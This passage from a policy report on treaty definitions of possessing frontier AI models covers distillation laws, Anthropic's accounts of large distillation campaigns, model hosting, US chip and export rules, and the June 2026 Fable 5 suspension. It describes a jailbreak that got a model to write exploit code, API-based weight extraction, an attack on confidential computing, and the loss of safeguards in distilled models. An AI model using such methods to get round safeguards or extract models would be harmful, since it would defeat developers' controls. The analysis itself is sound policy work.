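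The Act's duties fall on a "large developer", which has spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. E's firm has not spent that much, and even a costlier run might not have brought it under those duties. In practice, the distillation clause mostly covered the small, cheap models that a large laboratory distils from its own flagship model, and it would have worked well for those.

The amended Act does not seem to keep the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she objected to the bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 align the Act with a newer California law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The definition that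 IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, gives for the amended Act relies on training computation above 10²⁶ operations and has no separate category for distilled models.

The European Commission considered distillation but excluded most of the computation involved from the new model's total. A developer must count the computation that produced any existing weights it builds on or merges, but not the computation that trained the "parent" model in distillation. It must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, including data it discards, unless the data is public.

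| Text | What brings a model in | E's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A copy, with or without changes | Outside |
| RAISE Act as passed | Distillation costing over $5 million | Outside, because the training was too cheap |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Outside |
| EU guidelines | For the highest-risk class, a presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Below the line, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

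E's firm used R's answers rather than its weights, so R adds only 10²² FLOP to the EU total, the compute used to generate those answers. If the firm had started from R's weights, the total would have been above 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The campaigns against Claude

Most of the evidence that large laboratories distil their rivals' models through APIs comes from those rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on answers from Claude, its family of models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the laboratories mainly sought Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers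 against a marking scheme, a kind of distillation that New York's definition might miss.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

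The numbers then grew quickly. In June, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba. By September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the count for Alibaba had passed 151 million. These are the totals it gives for campaigns since February:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main target |
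|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, and cleaning up training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Training data for coding |

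Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company. These cases matter for a treaty because a laboratory can get a model's answers without opening an account with the developer.

The totals measure traffic, not all of which became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges.

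The American government backs the general charge. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It listed the American models each firm had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and described "systematic extraction", as quoted by CyberScoop. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

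China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, makes a similar point (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but objects to doing it covertly, at scale and without permission.

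The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 in particular is weaker. In July, Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of doing so. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle this. It says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in those ten days went to Claude Opus, a less powerful model than Fable, and it describes a different laboratory, Zhipu, trying to distil Fable's hacking skills and giving up. A treaty inspector would also have difficulty proving that one model was trained on another's answers.

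### How much ability gets across

The best public measurements of distillation come from laboratories that did it openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, its reasoning model of 671 billion weights. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, and 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5 percent. The same starting model scored only 47.0 percent on AIME when DeepSeek trained it with a long course of reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers.

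Far fewer answers can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained another 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on the 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15. In that time, the chips could have done at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/400 of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft.

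Both student models were already capable, and mathematics may be an unusually easy skill to pass on. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) evaluated weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged them about as good as ChatGPT, but careful tests showed that they had picked up its style and closed little of the gap on tasks the training examples did not cover.

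Anthropic now reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, because better reasoning helps across subjects. It gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model. These results may be compatible with the 2023 finding, since the student models in 2023 learned from finished chat answers, while the recent campaigns targeted the reasoning behind the answers.

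Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, because American firms are getting better at stopping distillation. That might leave a laboratory unable to keep up with later models, but it would not affect the model the laboratory already has.

### Where to stop

If the agreement leaves distilled models out, E's firm can acquire a good part of R's ability for about $100,000 without possessing anything that counts, and C's ministry could do the same with its own copy of R and then delete the original. But if the agreement covers every model trained on R's outputs, it covers almost every new model, because people post AI-written text all over the web and a model trained on web pages will have been trained on some of R's answers, whether or not its developer wanted them.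 The European Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A treaty that copied this exemption would need to deny it to data that the firm had published itself, or E's firm would post R's answers on a website before training on them.

A test based on intent would separate E's firm from a developer who picked up R's answers by accident, since five million purchased answers are hard to explain as an accident. But it would also cover a business in F that trains a small program to sort its email by copying R's decisions, and nobody needs to inspect that program. Permission should not be the test either, although Anthropic's complaint is largely about permission. If the laboratory in A sells E's firm the right to distil R, the resulting model is just as capable as one distilled without permission.

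A limit on the share of training data would miss E, because R's answers make up only 0.05 percent of the training data for E's model. A limit on the share of fine-tuning data would catch it, but the firm could get under the limit by adding enough filler. A limit on the absolute number of answers would be harder to evade this way, but the *s1* result suggests that it would have to be tiny to be safe.

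If the duty covered only one *generation* of distillation, E's firm could avoid it by distilling R into one model, distilling that model into another, and keeping only the second. With no limit, the duty would eventually spread to every new model through model outputs on the web. A rule with no limit works for fine-tuned copies only because each holder must first have had the file.

A *fresh test of ability* measures what the negotiators care about and makes the history of the training data much less important. But if the agreement applies the test to every model, it becomes a general limit on capability, and someone has to pay for all the tests.

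The most workable rule uses a model's origin to decide whether to test it, and its abilities to decide whether it counts as a covered model. A developer who knowingly trains a model on a covered model's outputs, or uses a covered model as a grader, would have to notify the agreement's technical body if the model being trained was already fairly large, perhaps above 10²⁴ FLOP of total training compute. The email sorter would fall far below that threshold, but E's model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it. The body would then test E's model for the abilities that made R a covered model, including biology and hacking, even if the firm had only asked R about code.

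If E's model reached the set level, it would become a covered model, and anyone who distilled it would also have to notify the body. If it fell short, the firm could keep it without further duties until it trained the model again. This also solves most of the problem of generations, because the duty to notify would continue only through models dangerous enough to reach the set level. The rule would still miss a firm that distils R secretly and denies it, and one that buys transcripts without asking which model wrote them. As with hosts, the duty should therefore apply to a developer who had cause to suspect where the data came from.

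## Running and hosting a model

Several companies may help run R. The drafter has to decide which of them to hold responsible, and whether to limit running a model separately from holding one.

### The companies behind one service

From outside, the data centre in B looks like one business, but as many as five companies may be involved:

| Party | What it supplies | What it can do with R's weights |
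|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Land, power, cooling and locks | Cut the power, or let someone in to remove the machines |
| Chip owner | The servers, often on lease | Take the servers back, with any files left on their disks |
| Cloud firm | The network, and the software that divides machines among customers | Copy the disks, switch machines off and, by default, read what is in memory |
| Operator | The software that runs R, and the list of permitted users | Run, copy, move or delete them |
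| Laboratory | The weights | Whatever its contract allows, unless it is also the operator |

One company often fills several of these roles. In B the laboratory is also the operator, and the cloud firm may own the building and the chips or rent both.

Owning the building or the chips gives the owner a lot of control over the machines but very little ability to use the model. Chip memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a lender that repossesses a rack of servers gets no weights from the chips. It may find them on the disks if the operator left them there unencrypted.

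The cloud firm can obtain the weights much more easily while the machines are running. Even if the files on the disks are encrypted, an administrator with enough access to an ordinary rented machine can copy the decrypted weights out of memory. Links of 400 gigabits per second are common inside AI clusters, and one could carry all of R to another server in 40 seconds. A careful cloud firm will restrict which employees can copy the weights, but B's courts could overrule the firm.

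### Four ways to host a model

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models in two ways that are easy to confuse. The older is Amazon Bedrock, which offers many laboratories' models. *Data protection*, in the Bedrock documentation, explains that a laboratory delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The laboratory has no access to those accounts and cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers.

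AWS also controls much of how people use the models on Bedrock. It manages the usage limits, according to Anthropic's documentation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, although customers in one enterprise programme are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS staff may review exchanges that the automatic checks flag, and AWS can suspend customers who break the rules. Amazon therefore has custody of these copies of the models and most of the control over them. Anthropic may have a contractual right to have a copy deleted, but Amazon staff would have to delete it.

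The newer service, Claude Platform on AWS, became generally available in May 2026. AWS (2026) states that Anthropic operates it and that customer data leaves AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says it differs from Bedrock in "who operates the service" and in its features. Customers still pay through their AWS accounts, according to AWS, so an inspector relying on invoices would wrongly conclude that Amazon operates both services.

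A laboratory can also rent machines and install its own software. Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing agreement with Nscale, a British cloud company, in August 2026, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. In a typical deal like this, the host has custody of whatever is on the machines and the laboratory controls it. But not every machine a laboratory rents holds a model. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes a lease for work on ordinary processors, not AI chips. A treaty that bound every company renting machines to a laboratory would include some that never hold any weights.

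*Confidential computing* is meant to let a host run a model it cannot read. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. Before the laboratory sends R's decryption key, it requests an *attestation* from the machine. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The laboratory sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the program it approved. The weights can then be read only inside the protected area.

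Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. It works well against a curious employee but less well against someone who can open the machine, as the host always can. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to put a probe between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They showed that the attack could defeat Nvidia's protection as well. A treaty could reasonably treat a commercial host with confidential computing as not possessing R, but it would be rash to extend that to a host whose own government wants the weights.

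Finally, a government may want to run a model on machines with no outside connection. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Google sells a version of its cloud, including its Gemini models, that runs on a customer's premises and never needs to contact Google. Once a model is on such machines, its developer cannot monitor its use, update its safeguards or switch it off.

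Google has combined its isolated version with Nvidia's confidential computing, so a ministry could have the machines and run the model without being able to read the weights.

| Arrangement | Custody | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Mostly Amazon, within its contract with Anthropic |
| A laboratory on rented machines | The host | The laboratory, though the host can switch the machines off |
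| The same, with confidential computing | The host, in a form it should be unable to read | The laboratory, with the same exception |
| An isolated government installation | The government | The government, except over copying if the hardware prevents it |

The last row helps answer whether having just one of the powers that make up control is enough to pass a control test. If C's ministry ran R on locked hardware, it could truthfully say that it was unable to copy the model, but it would still have everything the agreement is meant to address. The power to run a model when nobody else can stop it should therefore count as control on its own, but the power to switch it off should not, because landlords and electricity companies have that too.

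### How much one copy can do

Holding a model and running it are separate matters, because the same file can serve one person or millions, depending on the chips. DeepSeek published a day's figures for its own service in March 2025. The service ran two models of 671 billion weights each on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. In 24 hours it produced 168 billion tokens of output. For each server, that is

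168 billion ÷ 227 = 740 million tokens a day,

or 740,000 answers of 1,000 tokens. Users received about 21 tokens a second, so on average some 93,000 answers were in progress at once.

R is bigger than DeepSeek's models, and at 16 bits per weight it is slower to run. Suppose each server manages only a tenth as much, or 74 million tokens a day. One copy of R needs four servers:

| Who runs R | Copies loaded | Servers | Answers a day |
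|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry in C | 1 | 4 | About 300,000 |
| The data centre in B | 50 | 200 | About 15 million |

The ministry could let one analyst ask a hundred questions a day or keep about 160 automated agents writing around the clock. Both uses would count the same under a rule about holding R, because the ministry has the same 2,000 GB either way.

An agreement could therefore allow a state to hold R but limit how much hardware runs it. It might allow a research institute to run R on four servers, and an archive to store the files but not run them. A limit on tokens would follow actual use more closely, but only the operator knows how many tokens a model has produced, while other people can count chips. Better software gets more answers from the same machines, so a limit on chips would have to come down over time.

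Such a limit would be most effective against uses that need a large volume of output, such as a hacking campaign against thousands of targets or automated AI research, but it would do little to prevent a single dangerous answer. If the negotiators mainly fear that R could explain how to make a weapon, C's four servers are as dangerous as B's two hundred, and the agreement has to restrict who may run R at all.

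### The American rule on rented chips

The closest thing to a working law on large-scale hosting is an American rule of November 2026. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled the shipping of advanced chips but not their rental. It concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms.

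The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. Congress is considering a bill on the same subject, the Remote Access Security Act.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau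 or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, so it includes a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary.

The owner or operator of a data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if the data centre starts supplying such a company. Those that were already supplying one have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Data centres must also check who owns and controls their customers. An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made customer screening and the prevention of unauthorised remote access conditions for some chip exports.

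"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working at 16 bits, that is

990 × 16 = 15,840,

and the threshold is about 760 H100s. A White House estimate for an earlier rule gives the same answer. In Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The November rule adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

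A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies based in the United States are exempt as long as the government receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally abolishes the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, so American export law now has no separate category for weights, though it closely regulates who rents the chips they run on.

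### Whether a treaty could copy it

A treaty on possession could borrow the idea that a host's duty depends on how its machines are being used now. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A treaty needs a similar rule because a data centre may pass an inspection in March and take on R in June.

Checking the ultimate parent is also sensible, because C's ministry could otherwise rent machines in B through a local company. But the test suits corporate groups better than governments, so a treaty would also have to cover anyone acting on a state's behalf. The test can also miss joint ventures, since a company that two groups own equally may have no single ultimate parent.

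The threshold of 760 H100s is the weakest part for this purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep listed companies from training *or running* advanced models, but that many chips are far better suited to running a model than to training one. Training R on them would take almost 13 years, but they could hold 23 copies of R and produce about seven million answers a day, on the same cautious assumption as before. The threshold is almost 50 times the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, and like MIRI's first version, it is based on speed and leaves out memory.

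Adding up only linked sites has the same bias. A training run is hard to spread over unconnected data centres because its chips must exchange data constantly, but copies of a finished model can run without communicating with each other. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated hosts, run R at all of them and stay below the limit at each. A treaty would do better to add up all the chips one customer rents, wherever they are, and to set a much lower limit for anyone who runs a covered model.

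The American rule also differs in what triggers the duty, which depends on the customer and hardly at all on the model. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 chips for weather forecasting needs its host to have a licence, while a company from B could run R on the same chips without one. The only use the rule exempts is commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people. Hosts that rely on this exemption will have to find out what their customers are running, which hosts often say they cannot do.

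A list of suspect countries would be hard to put in a treaty that those countries are supposed to sign. The rule is also an export control, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. A treaty duty would have to bind hosts in every member state, including the one that proposed it.

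It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused related loans. Singapore's government said it did "not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was consulting the companies affected, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Singapore is in much the same position as state B, except that B would have negotiated its obligations, while Singapore's were written by Washington, which is threatening import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

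### Which state answers for the data centre in B

A treaty can assign a data centre to the state where it stands, to the state where the host has its headquarters, or to the state where the operator is based. In the worked example, the first test points to B and the other two point to A. Small changes in the facts give different results:

| Situation | Territory | Host's headquarters | Operator |
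|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud firm from A hosts R for the laboratory | B | A | A, through the laboratory |
| The cloud firm runs R itself, as Amazon does on Bedrock | B | A | A, through the cloud firm |
| The host is a company from B | B | B | A, through the laboratory |
| The cloud firm moves its headquarters to a state outside the agreement | B | Nobody | A, through the laboratory |
| B has not joined the agreement | Nobody | A | A, through the laboratory |

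The state responsible for Megaspeed's data centres would depend on the test used. A territorial test would make the Southeast Asian states responsible for the data centres on their territory. A test based on the host's headquarters would make Singapore responsible for all of them. The operator test points to China if Megaspeed's customers decide what runs on the chips.

The territorial test should come first, because only B can lawfully send inspectors into the site or order its power shut off. But a laboratory could escape the territorial duty by moving its service to a country outside the agreement, as in the last row of the table. The headquarters test covers that case if A must control what its companies do abroad, but a company can move its headquarters too. The operator test would still apply after that move, though it is harder to use because inspectors have to understand the contracts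 to know who the operator is.

An agreement could use all three tests without duplicating work. B would register and inspect the site. A would require its cloud firm and its laboratory to follow the rules wherever they operate, and would take over supervision if B were not a party to the agreement. One declaration could name both states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires when one state's weapons are on another's territory.

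### Should hosts have duties at all?

The case for binding hosts is mainly practical. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. A service like the one in B needs a building full of chips, a large power supply and a staff, so governments can find it. Hosts also keep good records of who rents what, for billing. And a host can stop a model in minutes, whereas a laboratory in another country may argue about an order for weeks.

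Cloud firms are partly right when they object that they do not know what their customers run. A firm that rents out whole machines may see only encrypted files and electricity use, and confidential computing is intended to prevent it from seeing more. Amazon, however, received the models on its Bedrock service from the laboratories and runs them itself. A fair rule would require more of a host that is also the operator. It could require a host that only rents out machines to ask each large customer in writing whether it will run a covered model, and to act if the host has cause to suspect that the answer was false.

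The second objection is about privacy. A data centre that runs R for a hospital or a law firm handles information that no inspector should read, and a duty to watch for dangerous use could make hosts inform on their customers. Amazon already keeps a month of traffic to some models, but a treaty would make the practice compulsory, perhaps in countries with no independent courts. Identifying who possesses R requires the customer's name, its ultimate parent, the number of chips it rents and the model it says it is running, but not anyone's prompts. The treaty could limit the host's duty to those facts and leave the operator to police individual users.

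Hosts can also fairly complain about duplicate reporting. If the building owner, the chip owner, the cloud firm and the laboratory each had to declare the copies in B, the agreement's secretariat would receive four reports of the same files, probably with four different totals. It would be enough for the operator to declare the model and the cloud firm to report the customer and the chips, so that the two reports can be checked against each other. The building owner and the chip owner would only have to admit inspectors and obey an order to shut down.

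The practical case for host duties weakens as models get smaller. At 4 bits per weight, R fits on one server, and thousands of companies rent out single servers. Applying the duties to all of them would lose the advantage of dealing with a few large firms, but exempting them would let D's firm rent a server for its compressed copy without any checks. Host duties would also add nothing in C's case, because the ministry owns its machines and would be reporting on itself.

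## Whether API access counts as possession

A business in F that uses R gets answers and, on some services, the probabilities of other tokens R might have produced. The operator keeps the weights, including those of any fine-tuned version the business pays for. It also keeps the program that runs them, the safeguards and usually a record of the requests.

A simple way to classify F is to suppose that the laboratory cuts off every customer and partner at midnight, and to ask what each still has in the morning:

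| Party | What it still has |
|---|---|
| A business in F with ordinary API access | Saved answers, and anything it made with them, such as software |
| A business in F with a fine-tuned version | The same, plus its own training examples |
| The firm in E | Its own model, running as before |
| The firm in D | Its compressed copy of R, running as before |
| The ministry in C | R, running as before |
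| The cloud firm in B | R's files, which it can run if it can decrypt them |

Under this *cut-off test*, a party possesses R if it could keep running R after its access was cut off. The businesses in F could not, including the one that paid for its own version. The firm in E has no copy of R either, but cutting off its access would not affect the model it has already trained.

The test doesn't account for what people have already learned. If someone in F learned from R last week how to make a nerve agent, closing the account this week is too late.

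An API can also leak a small part of the weights. To choose the next token, a model multiplies a list of numbers *h*, computed from the text so far, by a final grid of weights W:

scores = W h.

A user who gets the full token scores for enough different requests can work out W, the matrix that produces those scores, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for less than $20, and providers then restricted what their APIs return. If the hidden state *h* has 8,192 numbers and model R chooses among 100,000 tokens, W contains about 800 million weights, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of R and useless without the rest.

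### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States government cut off a frontier model's users in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one.

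On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters let the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company immediately. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

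Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that the company had to shut off both models for all of them, including Americans. Anthropic later explained that the order took effect at once and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. Fable replied at 9:57 p.m. Washington time, but the next attempt, a minute later, produced an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The shutdown had taken less than five hours.

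The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called it a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. When the company later tested eight other models, all eight, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

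Lutnick sent another letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. As quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), it lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A" and for the foreign employees of both those entities and Anthropic. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, so Fable stayed offline longer.

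The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Mythos was still available only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government over its foreign partners.

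One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, had sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that it dropped the suit after access returned. As a result, no judge decided whether giving someone access to a model is an export.

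### Whether access is an export

The first letter referred to "sending or taking" the model abroad "in any manner". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that it is unclear whether this includes using a model whose weights stay where they are. The second letter suggests that the Commerce Department thought it did, because the letter lifted the need for a licence to "export" Mythos so that trusted partners could "access" it.

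Under American export law, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, called a *deemed export*. A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a quick look at an item does not always count as a release, and neither does a chance to see technology that nobody has revealed. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases the model by answering a question.

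The Bureau's advisory opinions on cloud computing support this view. Under these opinions, letting a foreigner use software in the cloud is not an export unless the foreigner receives technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied on the opinions for years and that they were still on the Bureau's website in June.

The order had a firmer basis for Anthropic's own foreign staff, at least for those who work directly with the weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that their access to the weights is probably a release. Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thinks that weights fit export law best, but notes that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

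The Commerce Department could have answered that access allows *distillation*, in which a rival trains a similar model on millions of Claude's answers. If that is possible, selling answers may amount to handing over the model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing access one.

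This is a good argument about the American regulations but a weaker one about what a treaty should say. The firm in E needed $100,000 worth of answers and about $4,000 of computing, which isn't very laborious. Even so, distillation is a reason to watch customers who buy millions of answers, but it doesn't justify treating someone who asks for a recipe as an importer of the model.

Another theory treats each answer as the export. The statute defines technology to include information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable wrote part of a controlled hacking tool for a customer abroad, that answer could be controlled technology. Release would be easy to establish, since Anthropic clearly sends Fable's answers to customers.

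The theory fits the June order badly. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify which controlled items the answers might help to make. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein writes that to block all of the model's answers, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

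The theory is more useful for a treaty because it addresses the case that the cut-off test misses, where a single answer is dangerous. An agreement could forbid operators to supply instructions for particular weapons, regardless of who asks or which model writes them. This rule would regulate content, so it would not need a definition of possession.

The order's other legal basis was also odd. Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter applied to foreign persons from any country. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked what evidence the Commerce Department had and whether it had tested other models by the same standard.

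Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds its case persuasive, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a cautious official would stop the export first and argue about the details later. That is a sensible way to handle an emergency, but it assumes that access is an export, and the critics have the better reading of the existing rules on that point.

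### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had begun work on this gap before the June order. The House's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item subject to U.S. export law, over a network connection, from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Access can be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", although the bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability.

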